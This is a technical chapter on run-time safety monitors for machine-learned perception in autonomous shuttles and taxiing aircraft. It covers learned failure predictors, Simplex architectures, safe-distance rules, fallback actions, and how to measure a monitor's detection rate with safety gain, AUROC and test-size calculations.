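Safety also depends on how the system responds to an alarm. In Chen and colleagues' opening example, the monitor flags a pedestrian as suspicious because no pedestrian appeared in that part of the image in the training data. On the shuttle's route, the detection could be a real person climbing over a barrier, so the alarm should trigger braking. Discarding the detection as implausible would create the same danger as the anomaly detector does in Borg and colleagues' emergency-braking system.

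### Monitors trained to predict failure

Developers can also train a model to predict when the ML component will fail. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues did this for a network that reads speed-limit signs. They started with 4,110 small photographs of signs, on which the network was 98% accurate, and applied every combination of five levels of haze and five levels of blur to make 25 degraded datasets, with 102,750 images in all. They then measured the network's accuracy on each dataset and gave every image in that dataset the same label.

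| Network's accuracy on the dataset | Response | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | Normal driving | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | Limited top speed | 7 |
| Below 40% | Handover to a person, or stop | 3 |

A second neural network, the monitor, learned to predict the label from the image. It was right for 92% of the test images.

That figure should be compared with 60%, which a monitor would score by always answering "normal driving", since 15 of the 25 datasets have that label. Vardal and colleagues also shuffled the images before splitting them into training and test sets, so the monitor had almost certainly trained on other versions of the photographs in its test. More importantly, each label describes a whole dataset, not a single output. In a dataset where the network is 72% accurate, a monitor that matched the labels perfectly would still report normal driving for the 28% of answers that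 are wrong. The method also assumes that real conditions resemble the artificial haze and blur, and it would miss an error with another cause.

The idea is still useful because it ties the alarm to measured performance rather than to unfamiliarity alone. Vardal and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration and plan to use more realistic degradations.

Another design predicts what will happen to the whole vehicle. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, use an aircraft that has to stay within 5 m of a runway's centreline as it taxis. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line using camera images, and the aircraft steers by that estimate. The safety metric is

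y = |actual distance from the centreline| − 5 m,

so a value of zero or more violates the requirement. The monitor takes the recent values of y, the recent outputs of the neural network, and a description of the situation, such as cloud cover and the angle of the sun. From these it forecasts a range of likely values for y over the next moments. To be cautious, it uses the bad end of that range. If the aircraft is 3.5 m from the line, y is −1.5. The most likely forecast might be −0.5, but if the worst 5% of the range lies above zero, a cautious monitor raises an alarm.

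Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting models in simulations of the aircraft and of a car keeping its lane, using more than 7,500 hours of processor time. The Temporal Fusion Transformer predicted violations best when it forecast exactly as far ahead as the system's minimum reaction time. The monitor doesn't need access to the network's internals or training data, which helps developers whose supplier keeps them secret. Because it predicts danger to the vehicle, it also ignores errors that don't cause any.

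Its weakness is that it needs the true value of the safety metric up to the present. The taxiing aircraft can get this from satellite positioning. The shuttle's equivalent metric would compare its stopping distance with the distance to the nearest person in its path. If the detector has missed that person, the distance to them has to come from another sensor. The forecast also relies on danger building up gradually. The shuttle takes about 2.8 seconds to stop, and the metric's history gives little warning of someone who will step out from behind a van in two seconds.

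A third design produces rules that people can read. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, ran an object detector on labelled road images and recorded when it missed an object. Their algorithm sorted the images into ten groups by weather, scene, time of day and properties such as brightness and blur. Each group has a typical example and a fuzzy rule, which applies to an image to the degree that the image resembles the example. All the groups counted as reliable except two, one with clear nights and one with overcast days in city streets. A reviewer can question these rules, for instance by asking why a group with snow counts as reliable.

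Salvi and colleagues removed the two unreliable groups from the operating conditions and tested the monitor on the remaining validation images, of which there were about 2,300. The next table shows the results for hazardous misses, which were failures to detect a stopped car ahead. All figures are percentages of the images. The columns correspond to what the paper calls safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost.

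| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses not caught | Safe outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.15 | 0.23 | 43.1 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.22 | 0.35 | 39.1 |
| Decision tree | 0.11 | 0.38 | 39.6 |
| Neural network | 0.48 | 0.09 | 76.9 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.00 | 0.50 | 3.2 |

Salvi and colleagues claim in the abstract that the fuzzy monitor increases safety more than other monitors do, but it caught none of the hazardous misses. It rejected few safe outputs because it rarely raised an alarm. They argue that there was little safety left to gain once they had excluded the bad conditions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the neural network caught most of the hazardous misses under the same conditions, although it also rejected three quarters of the safe outputs. The test included only about a dozen hazardous misses, so these detection figures are imprecise.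 The rules may be more useful for writing the ODD than for monitoring single images.

### Assuring a monitor that is itself learned

Every monitor in this section derives something from data, whether a set of limits, a threshold or a whole network. Reviewers who distrust the detector because it learned from examples have the same reason to distrust a learned monitor. Adding a second such monitor to check the first would raise the same problem.

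The best argument for accepting a learned monitor is that testing can end this regress. The safety case needs a detection rate, which testers can measure without understanding the monitor's internals. The monitor doesn't have to be perfect, since one that reliably catches 90% of the dangerous errors cuts the number of undetected ones to a tenth. There may also be no alternative to a learned monitor. Dario and colleagues observe that rules about neuron values are opaque and mean little for system safety, and that there is no straightforward substitute for a neural network in complex vision tasks.

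In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) propose a way to make the argument rigorous. Engineers can sometimes argue that a conventional program is possibly perfect, meaning that it may contain no faults. Bensalem and colleagues think this is unlikely for a neural network because its failures are too easy to find. They hope instead to give a statistical guarantee for a network together with a box monitor. The guarantee requires a limit on the error rate inside each feature box and an estimate of how often future inputs will fall inside the boxes. They leave combining the two to future work, so the overall guarantee doesn't exist yet.

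One argument for restricting monitors to verifiable logic is the amount of testing this evidence requires, since each new version of the detector or the monitor needs another test with hundreds of dangerous errors. A monitor that learned from the same images as the detector may share its gaps, and a test set from the same source won't reveal them. Reviewers can work out in advance when an explicit rule will fail. Bensalem and colleagues themselves say that ultra-high reliability is possible, though not trivial, for systems with a clear specification.

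But verifiable logic isn't enough to make a monitor effective. Engineers could completely verify the handful of comparisons in a box monitor, yet Wu and colleagues' monitors let many bad inputs through. Salvi and colleagues' rules are readable but caught no hazardous misses. In both cases, engineers need test data to determine whether the limits or rules are related to the errors.

A sensible policy is to use verifiable checks for every error they can catch and to credit a learned monitor only with the detection rate that tests support. On the shuttle, a learned monitor might be worth adding for people lying on the road, whom the laser can't detect. If tests support an 80% detection rate for them, the developers can claim that rate in the safety case, but they still have to deal with the 20% it misses by changing the vehicle or the route.

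## Independent checks and fallback actions

Developers can check what the vehicle is about to do instead of looking for errors in the detector. If the shuttle's driving software plans to continue at 25 km/h, a separate program can calculate whether the shuttle could still stop before the nearest obstacle. This program requires no information about how the detector works, but it needs a trustworthy measurement of what is ahead and a way to operate the brakes whatever the driving software commands.

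### Simplex and run-time assurance

The best-known version of this design is Simplex, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". A complex controller does the normal driving. A much simpler controller, which engineers have verified, can do little except keep the vehicle safe. A switch gives control to the simple controller before the vehicle leaves the safe envelope, the set of states from which the simple controller can still prevent an accident. If the switch always acts in time, the vehicle stays safe however badly the complex controller drives.

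Rushby explains in *Runtime Certification* (2008) that monitoring can ensure only that something bad does not happen, not that something good eventually does. For example, if an autonomous shuttle must "eventually" reach the next stop, a monitor can never detect a violation, because the shuttle could still arrive later. If the shuttle must arrive within ten minutes, the monitor can detect a violation when the deadline passes.

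ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, applies the Simplex idea, under the name run-time assurance, to functions too complex to verify by the usual methods. As Schirmer, Torens and colleagues explain in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, a safety monitor watches the complex function and switches to an assured recovery function when it detects a violation. "Assured" means that sufficient evidence shows the part meets "an acceptable level of rigor". The 2021 edition treats the coverage of the monitor, the recovery function and the whole arrangement separately, so a weak recovery function can be identified even when the monitor detects violations well. Schirmer and colleagues add that such standards describe what a monitor must achieve but give no guidance on how to build one.

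Run-time assurance has considerable commercial appeal because developers hope that regulators will let them change the complex function without recertifying the aircraft, as *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes. That works only if the monitor and fallback can also handle the new version's errors. Cofer also asks whether anyone can define a monitor and fallback that are easier to verify than the learned component. This is possible for a distance rule, as long as something other than the learned component measures the distance.

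### A safe-distance rule

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, is a set of such rules for road vehicles. Its longitudinal rule gives the smallest safe gap to a vehicle ahead that is travelling in the same direction:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2c)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear vehicle and v_f is the speed of the front vehicle. The rear vehicle may accelerate at a rate of up to a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front vehicle brakes at a rate of at most c. A negative result counts as zero.

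Suppose the shuttle follows a car and both are travelling at 25 km/h, or 6.94 m/s. The shuttle responds in 0.5 s, may accelerate at 1 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 3 m/s². The car can brake at 8 m/s². The gap must be at least 3.47 + 0.13 + 9.24 − 3.01 = 9.8 m.

For a person standing still, the last term is zero and the distance rises to 12.8 m. The shuttle's time budget gave 11.5 m before the margin because it assumed that the shuttle holds its speed while the brakes respond. RSS assumes that the shuttle is still speeding up during that time, which is the better assumption for a check on software that may be wrong.

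The arithmetic is easy to verify, but the constants need evidence from brake tests. If wet leaves reduce the shuttle's braking to 2 m/s², the gap behind the car has to be 14.4 m. RSS also aims only to keep a vehicle from causing accidents, not to prevent every accident involving it. If someone steps out 5 m ahead of the shuttle, it may hit them even if it was obeying the distance rule until then. The shuttle's safety requirement makes no exception for collisions that are someone else's fault, so compliance with RSS alone can't show that the shuttle meets it.

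### The aircraft taxiing studies

Researchers have repeatedly tried run-time assurance on the task that Sharifi and colleagues simulated, steering an aircraft along a runway's centreline with a neural network. The network in Boeing's TaxiNet system uses a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) gives Boeing's main requirement as staying within 1.5 m of the line.

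Collins Aerospace and three partners built a monitored version on a Boeing taxiing platform, with support from the US defence research agency DARPA. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) presents it as a demonstration of how several technologies could make such a system safe. Cofer's slides from the same year describe three ways of estimating the aircraft's position without the network:

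- The GPS monitor adds up the satellite receiver's velocity readings. It is the preferred source.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it can correct the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration readings, and serves when the other two are unavailable.

A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt, depending on where it is and where it would stop. The team generated both parts from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct. Another monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, but the system uses it only to decide whether to resume taxiing after a temporary intervention.

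The team deliberately trained the network badly to provoke errors. They trained one version only on morning images and had it taxi the aircraft at 16:00, then trained another only on afternoon images and had it taxi at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These results support the architecture, but the slides don't give the number of runs or the rate of missed errors. A badly trained network is also a fairly easy test for the monitor, because its errors tend to be large and persistent.

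In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, NASA researchers He, Schumann and Yu (2022) later examined more closely when a centreline network fails. They counted a simulated run as a success if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet (12 m) of the line. The success rate was satisfactory only between about 9:00 and 13:00, because earlier images were too dark and afternoon images included the aircraft's own shadow. Simulated dirt on the lens was harmless in many positions but could have severe effects near the horizon or close to the front wheel. Their monitor therefore compares the position of a blockage with a map of risky regions, so that it doesn't raise an alarm for every speck.

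A follow-up, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024), adds a second network that performs worse overall but is less sensitive to dirt. The switch selects this network when dirt appears in a critical place. If neither network meets the requirements, a conventional fallback takes over. One rule limits how often the system may switch back and forth. Another permits operation from 9:00 to 14:30, but the paper reports that performance drops after 14:00, so the cutoff looks half an hour too late.

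### What an envelope check can see

A distance rule is reliable only if the distances it uses are accurate. If the shuttle's checker takes its list of people from the camera detector, it will let the shuttle drive towards a pedestrian the detector has missed, even though the checker's formula is correct.

Some of the NASA rules check the network using only its own outputs. One rule forbids the aircraft from being right of the centreline and pointing further right for more than ten seconds, but the network estimates both the position and the heading. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, found that TaxiNet sometimes mistakes a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline. The aircraft then steers towards the edge while the network's estimates show it returning to the centreline, so the rule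 is not triggered. Comparing the estimates with a GPS position would reveal the error.

The shuttle's laser could do the same for a missed pedestrian, within its physical limits. Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, describes a security robot that drove into a toddler at a Californian shopping centre in 2016. The child had fallen over, and the robot could not detect him on the ground. The shuttle's laser, mounted at knee height, also cannot detect someone lying on the ground.

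Different sensors can also fail for the same reason. Heavy rain puts drops on the camera lens and scatters the laser beam, so the camera and the laser sensor may both miss the same person. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), which also uses the taxiing example, lists invisible or obscured centreline markings among the causes of leaving the runway. In the Collins design, worn paint would affect both the network and the computer-vision monitor, leaving only the GPS and inertial monitors unaffected.

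A safety case that calls the check independent therefore has to specify what the check is independent of. The next table lists the evidence for the shuttle.

| What is separate | Evidence | How both could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Records of which people each sensor misses in the same rain, glare and dirt | Heavy rain affects camera and laser |
| Data | A list of the recordings used to train or tune each part | Engineers tuned the laser's noise filter on the detector's training drives, which included no children |
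| Hardware | Wiring diagrams, and tests that cut the power or overload a processor | One fuse supplies both sensors |
| Developers | Separate teams, specifications and reviewers | Both teams received a requirement that mentions only upright people |
| Failure analysis | A search for shared causes by someone who built neither part | Each team's analysis assumes that the other part works |

The first row deserves the most weight because it measures joint failures directly. Multiplying the two miss rates would understate the risk if the sensors tend to miss the same people. Separate development alone is weak evidence that failures are independent, and retraining the same network is even weaker evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues trained five versions of TaxiNet from different starting weights, and in some positions the versions confidently agreed on a wrong answer.

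Similar parts can still help. Rushby points out that identical computers running identical software usually differ slightly in their internal state and sensor readings, so one may keep working through an event that makes another fail. Developers can claim this benefit for the faults they have tested it on.

### Choosing a fallback

The right action after an alarm depends on the cause of the alarm and on where the vehicle is.

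| Fallback | When it suits | Main weakness | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The monitor is uncertain and nothing is close | Too weak if a person is already in the braking zone | Stopping distances at the lower speed |
| Stop | Someone may be in the path | The vehicle may stop in a dangerous place, or another may hit it from behind | Brake tests, and a map of places where it must not stop |
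| Switch sensor | One sensor has a lasting fault, such as a dirty lens | The other sensor may share the problem or see less | Error rates when driving on the second sensor alone |
| Hand over to a person | The vehicle is already safe and needs a decision | People need time to understand the situation | Measured response times of operators who weren't expecting an alarm |

Cofer notes that slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives both the network and the monitor time to improve their estimates, which avoids unnecessary stops on the runway. Handing over to a remote operator is the least suitable response to a missed pedestrian. If the operator takes five seconds to react, the shuttle travels 35 m at full speed, so it has to stop before asking the operator for help.

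Stopping is itself dangerous where the vehicle would block something that can't stop in time. If the shuttle's route crossed a railway and the monitor raised an alarm while the shuttle was on the tracks, the shuttle should drive off them at walking pace, using the laser to check the way ahead. It should also enter the crossing only if there is room on the far side.

Masson describes a real case of this problem, a robot that the French company Sterela was developing to measure runway lights at night. If an aircraft has to make an emergency landing, the robot must leave the runway, and the first plan was for it to drive off by itself. The hazard analysts concluded that nobody could rely on this, because the navigation, battery, sensors and motors would all need certification, and the robot might run out of charge on the way. They recommended a highly reliable position signal instead, so that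 an operator can fetch the robot. A safety case for that plan would have to show that the operator can reach the robot before the aircraft arrives.

A fallback can also do more harm than the fault it responds to. Rushby recounts a 1997 incident in which the display system of an American Airlines Airbus A300 classified a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset itself, which blanked the instruments. The roll was real, and the pilots were trying to recover from it. Developers should therefore analyse what each fallback does when the alarm is false and when the situation is already bad.

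### Showing that the fallback finishes in time

The shuttle's 13.5 m braking zone is based on level ground and a steady speed, but an alarm may come on a slope or while the shuttle is accelerating. On a 5% downhill slope, braking falls from 3 to about 2.5 m/s², and the shuttle needs 13.1 m to react and stop. If it is accelerating on level ground when the alarm comes, it needs the 12.8 m calculated above. The zone's 2 m margin is enough for either condition alone, but if the shuttle is accelerating downhill, it needs 14.6 m and hits the person. Testing each condition separately would miss this, so the developers need to calculate the stopping distance for the worst combinations and then confirm the results with braking tests.

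Reachability analysis does this calculation systematically. Chakraborty and colleagues consider each starting state x of a simulated aircraft, meaning its position and heading, and compute

V(x) = min l(x(t)), taken over the next ten seconds,

where l is the distance to the edge of the runway, negative once the aircraft has left it. If V(x) is zero or less, the aircraft will leave the runway from that state. They approximated V with a neural network, using about a million sampled states. The whole computation took around 15 hours, and they estimate that simulating every trajectory would have taken 70 days. An approximation by a neural network is not a proof, but it is a good way to find the states that engineers should test.

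They then trained a monitor to recognise images from unsafe states. On five simulated runways, at a time of day missing from its training data, it flagged an average of 99.2% of these images. The fallback slowed the aircraft when the monitor raised an alarm, but the share of states from which the aircraft left the runway fell only from 25.75% to 14.83%, a reduction of 42%.

The gap is large partly because an aircraft very close to the edge can't turn back in time, even after a correct alarm. The fallback also braked gently, reducing the speed by 0.01 m/s for each flagged image. At the system's 25 images a second, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s would need 20 seconds and 50 m to stop. Harder braking might have saved more runs. The 99.2% includes late alarms, so it isn't a detection rate.

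Filters against false alarms can also use up the room an aircraft has before it leaves the runway. One rule from He and colleagues raises an alarm when a heading error of more than 10 degrees has lasted for over ten seconds. At 5 m/s, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off the line drifts 8.7 m sideways in that time. One of the runways that Chakraborty and colleagues simulated has only 10 m on either side of the line.

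Calculations and simulations do not establish whether the real machine will carry out a fallback command. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests that used mitigation manoeuvres to direct an aircraft in response to safety hazards. A vehicle can also check its own fallback in service. Schirmer and colleagues give the example of requiring an aircraft to gain height within three seconds of a climb command. The shuttle could apply a second, separate brake if it is not slowing down 0.3 s after a stop command, provided the braking zone allows for the delay.

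### Generating rules and checking that they aren't too strict

Engineers who write safety rules by hand can easily write a set that is safe and useless. SMOF, a method from the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, looks for rules that avoid both problems. Masson describes the procedure:

1. Analyse the hazards and turn each one that the monitor can influence into an invariant, a condition that must always hold.
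2. Divide the states that the monitor can observe into safe, warning and catastrophic ones, so that the system can't reach a catastrophe without passing through a warning.
3. List the interventions available to the monitor, such as braking or blocking a movement, with their effects and the conditions under which they work.
4. Let a model checker, a program that examines every state of a model, search for interventions that cut all paths from warning to catastrophe.
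5. Check that the rules for different invariants don't contradict one another.

Suppose the shuttle must never exceed 27 km/h, can accelerate at 1 m/s², and has brakes that take half a second to act. It could gain 1.8 km/h in that time, so the warning states begin at 25.2 km/h, just above its normal speed. The last step matters when one rule requires the shuttle to stop for an obstacle and another requires it to clear the railway crossing.

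Permanent braking would satisfy the speed rule, so SMOF also tests for permissiveness. In the strict version, the system must be able to get from every non-catastrophic state to every other one. A weaker version requires only that it can reach each non-catastrophic state from its starting state, which would allow an emergency stop that permanently immobilises the shuttle.

A factory robot from Kuka, for example, must not extend its arm while its platform is moving above a set speed. With braking as the only intervention, SMOF found a safe strategy but not a permissive one. Brakes can't hold the arm in, so the monitor would have to keep the platform slow even with the arm folded. After the engineers added a second intervention, the tool found a strategy that met both requirements. Masson's extensions of the method help explain such failures, suggest new interventions, and let engineers relax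 the permissiveness test to cover only the tasks the robot has to perform. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* reports that the method has also been used for a robot that feeds livestock.

The result is a proof about a model that assumes the observations are correct and each intervention has its stated effect, so it does not cover a laser that misses a person or tyres that slide. It also covers only the hazards that someone specified for the monitor. For the runway robot, the analysts examined 1,623 possible deviations and extracted ten highly critical hazards, of which the monitor could address four. Addressing some of the others depended on operating rules, such as having the control tower confirm that no other activity is planned on the runway.

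### Keeping the ML component from disturbing the monitor

The Simplex argument fails if the complex controller can interfere with the parts that are supposed to contain it. If the shuttle's detector and its distance check share a processor, a crowded scene might keep the detector busy and delay the check. A software fault could overwrite the monitor's memory, flood the data network, or keep sending throttle commands while the monitor commands braking. Because developers can't offer strong evidence that the ML component behaves correctly, engineers assign it a low integrity level, and they can't justify a higher level for a monitor that works only if the component behaves correctly.

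The fallback needs the same protection. Masson discusses a design that first tries a gentle stop and then, if necessary, a hard one. The gentle stop is part of the main controller and is unavailable when that controller has failed, so the hard stop must work without the controller.

Even the signal that activates a backup can depend on the part that has failed. In 2005, according to Rushby, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the healthier one was in charge. It produced the right commands but could not send them. The backup systems did not take over, because the computers' own signals indicated that at least one of them was still working.

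On the shuttle, the monitor should have its own processor, power supply and connection to the brakes, and its brake command must override the throttle. The monitor from He and Schumann can run on a separately configured chip and needs very little computation compared with the network. The monitor may read the detector's boxes, but it has to treat them as unverified and keep working when a box is malformed or missing. The brakes should also engage if the monitor's regular "safe to proceed" signal stops, so that the shuttle halts if the monitor stops running.

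Engineers can test this separation by deliberately causing faults. They can crash the detector, overload its processor, fill the data network and cut the camera's power, each time with an obstacle in the shuttle's path. The monitor has to command the brakes within its usual time in every test.

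## Testing how many dangerous errors the monitor detects

To test a monitor, developers collect cases in which the ML component was right and cases in which it made a dangerous error, and count how often the monitor raises an alarm in each group. It is hard to find enough dangerous errors and to show that they resemble the ones the component will make in service.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

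Guerin and colleagues define three measures that compare a vehicle's behaviour with and without its monitor. They score everything that happens after the model's output in two ways. The safety score S is low if a collision follows, and the mission score M is low if the vehicle makes little progress. If f is the model, m the monitor and f* an imaginary model that is always right, then

- safety gain = average of S(f with m) − S(f)
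- residual hazard = average of S(f*) − S(f with m)
- availability cost = average of M(f) − M(f with m)

The averages cover every situation in the ODD, weighted by how often each one occurs. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor.

Nobody can calculate these averages exactly, because that would take the right answer for every input and a forecast of everything that follows. Guerin and colleagues therefore estimate them from a labelled test set or a simulator, on the assumption that it represents the ODD. In the simplest version, the model is either right or wrong in each of n test cases, and the measures become counts:

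- safety gain = wrong outputs that the monitor rejects / n
- residual hazard = wrong outputs that the monitor accepts / n
- availability cost = correct outputs that the monitor rejects / n

The share of errors caught is the safety gain divided by the sum of the safety gain and the residual hazard. This share equals the detection rate required for a safety case only if late alarms count as misses and "wrong" means dangerous.

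The simple counts can make a monitor look much better than it is. In a driving simulator, Guerin and colleagues had a pedestrian step out from between parked cars. Their monitor stopped the car if image contrast dropped too low or bounding boxes changed implausibly from one image to the next. They ran 53 simulations, most of them with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare or noise, and scored the results both ways.

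| What they scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in single images | 18.7% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Accidents and driving time | 7.5% | 7.5% | 80% |

Measured on single images, the monitor caught 76% of the errors and rejected only about one in twelve correct images. But it prevented only about four of eight accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. Part of that loss comes from the set-up, in which the first alarm ended the drive, but a monitor that rejects correct images this often would stop any car within seconds.

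The simple counts also leave out the harm that false alarms can do. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor that checks emergency landing sites for a drone. It removed about 80% of the hazard when they scored each site separately, but only a third when they scored where the drone would come down. The second figure is lower because, if the monitor rejects a good site, the drone may find no other and have to parachute down wherever it is.

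### Why accuracy and AUROC don't support a safety claim

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the monitor is correct, whether or not it raises an alarm. It is nearly useless when errors are rare. The shuttle makes one dangerous error per 10,000 km, which is 400 hours of driving and 14.4 million images, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be correct on almost all of them.

Researchers more often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct outputs rejected at every alarm threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct output, so random scoring gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

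However, a vehicle runs at one threshold, and AUROC averages over all of them. The shuttle is allowed only one needless stop per 40 hours (1.44 million images), so only the extreme left end of the curve matters. Suppose 0.1% of safe images score higher than every dangerous error, and all other safe images score lower. The AUROC is then 99.9%, but any threshold low enough to catch a single error also produces at least 36 false alarms an hour.

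A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many unfamiliar images. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) tested a well-known detector on three image collections. With the threshold set to reject 5% of familiar images, the detector missed 11.4% of the unfamiliar ones in a collection where its AUROC was 97.9%, and 50.9% in one where its AUROC was 89.9%. On the shuttle, rejecting 5% of familiar images would cause 1,800 false alarms an hour.

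For surveillance video at ten images a second, the same rate as the shuttle's, *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) reports that thresholds low enough to catch 90% of abnormal images produced a median of about 31,900 false alarms an hour, out of 36,000 images. It is more useful to fix the false-alarm rate and report how many events the system detects. *Unsupervised spiking feature learning for event-based pedestrian crossing detection* (2026) does this for a detector of people crossing the road, which found 83.5% of crossings in synthetic data at a false-positive rate of 10%, and 71.6% at 5%. A vehicle-fleet monitor in *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) found 52.9% of anomalies at 5%, but only 23.4% at 1%.

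AUROC can also stay the same while a monitor stops meeting its requirement. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) chose thresholds under one set of conditions for rejecting uncertain laser detections of cars, then used them unchanged under another. A threshold chosen in clear weather let too many wrong detections through in rain, although the AUROC had not fallen.

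### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used the three measures to compare monitors for a landing system that finds the runway in a camera image. Their experiment is one of the few that test several types of monitor on the same model and score them all by the model's actual errors.

The images come from LARD, a public collection of landing approaches. After removing training images outside the ODD, Dario and colleagues had 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. They tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each image. Some test images are outside the ODD.

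The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small version of a widely used object detector, trained further on the runway images. It counted as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or drew a box where there was no runway. By that count, it was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. But it found only 78.1% of the runways, which would imply errors on at least 21.9% of images, so the two figures don't quite agree.

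Dario and colleagues added three monitors: a rule check on the aircraft's position and attitude, a check on four simple image properties, and a box monitor on the network's internal values. In the next table, the first three columns of figures are the percentages of all test images that they reported. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of errors caught | Share of images rejected |
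|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Position rules | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 23% | 21% |
| Image check | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 20% | 19% |
| Box monitor | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 20% | 11% |
| Rules and image check | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 37% | 35% |
| Rules and box monitor | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 37% | 28% |
| Image check and box monitor | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 35% | 27% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 48% | 41% |

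Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors. They also rejected correct outputs on 31.1% of all images, which is 39% of the images the detector got right.

The last two columns matter most, because a monitor that rejects a given share of images at random catches the same share of errors. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught 41% of the errors, so the three monitors did only slightly better than chance. The exception is the box monitor, which caught nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have. Accuracy would give the wrong ranking here, because 79.8% of the images are handled correctly with no monitor and only 58.4% with all three.

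It is fair to judge the position rules somewhat leniently, because they are meant to reject images from outside the ODD even when the detector is right. How much they reduce availability therefore depends on how many such images the testers include, and the reduction would be much smaller on routine approaches.

The three monitors' separate gains add up to 12.7 points, but their combined gain is 9.7, so the overlap isn't negligible. Dario and colleagues call the monitors complementary on the grounds that the combined gain nearly matches the sum of the separate gains.

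None of these figures is a detection rate for dangerous errors, because they give a slightly misplaced box the same weight as a missed runway and are calculated per image instead of per landing.

### A perfect score from rejecting everything

In a second test, Dario and colleagues altered the 2,212 images with five kinds of corruption (brightness, defocus blur, frosted-glass blur, fog and Gaussian noise), each at three levels of severity. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so they tested only the image check and the box monitor. The next table shows four of the 15 results for the image check.

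| Corruption | Images with an error | Errors caught | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Moderate defocus blur | 42.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate fog | 26.1% | 76% | 79% |
| Moderate frosted-glass blur | 38.6% | 16% | 19% |

Under mild noise, the image check reduced the residual hazard from 31.9% to zero, but it did so by rejecting about 99.8% of the images, including nearly all of the 68.1% that the detector handled correctly. It detected the noise but could not distinguish dangerous noisy images from safe ones. The residual hazard alone therefore overstates the monitor's quality. Under moderate fog and frosted-glass blur, the check did slightly worse than random rejection.

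The availability cost can also mislead here. It fell from 67.9% under mild noise to 18.4% under severe noise because the detector had fewer correct outputs left to lose. The monitor was rejecting practically every image at both levels.

Dario and colleagues argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable for such images because these corruptions are rare in practice. That is reasonable if the system can tolerate stopping whenever the corruptions occur. The result then supports the claim that the system won't operate with a noisy camera, but not the claim that the monitor detects the detector's errors. For the monitors as a whole, Dario and colleagues conclude that current levels of availability "remain insufficient for deployment in safety-critical systems".

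### How many errors a test needs

The shuttle's accident target requires a detection rate of about 99.5%. If a monitor's true rate were exactly 99.5%, it would detect n independent dangerous errors in a row with probability 0.995ⁿ. The developers can reject that possibility, and any lower rate, with 95% confidence once the probability drops to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 598.

They therefore need to test the monitor on 598 dangerous errors, and it must detect all of them. If they wait for these errors to happen on the road, at one per 10,000 km, the test requires about 6 million km, which would take a single shuttle 27 years of nonstop driving.

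| Errors, all detected | Detection rate supported with 95% confidence | Driving needed |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 90% | 290,000 km |
| 59 | 95% | 590,000 km |
| 299 | 99% | 3 million km |
| 598 | 99.5% | 6 million km |
| 2,995 | 99.9% | 30 million km |

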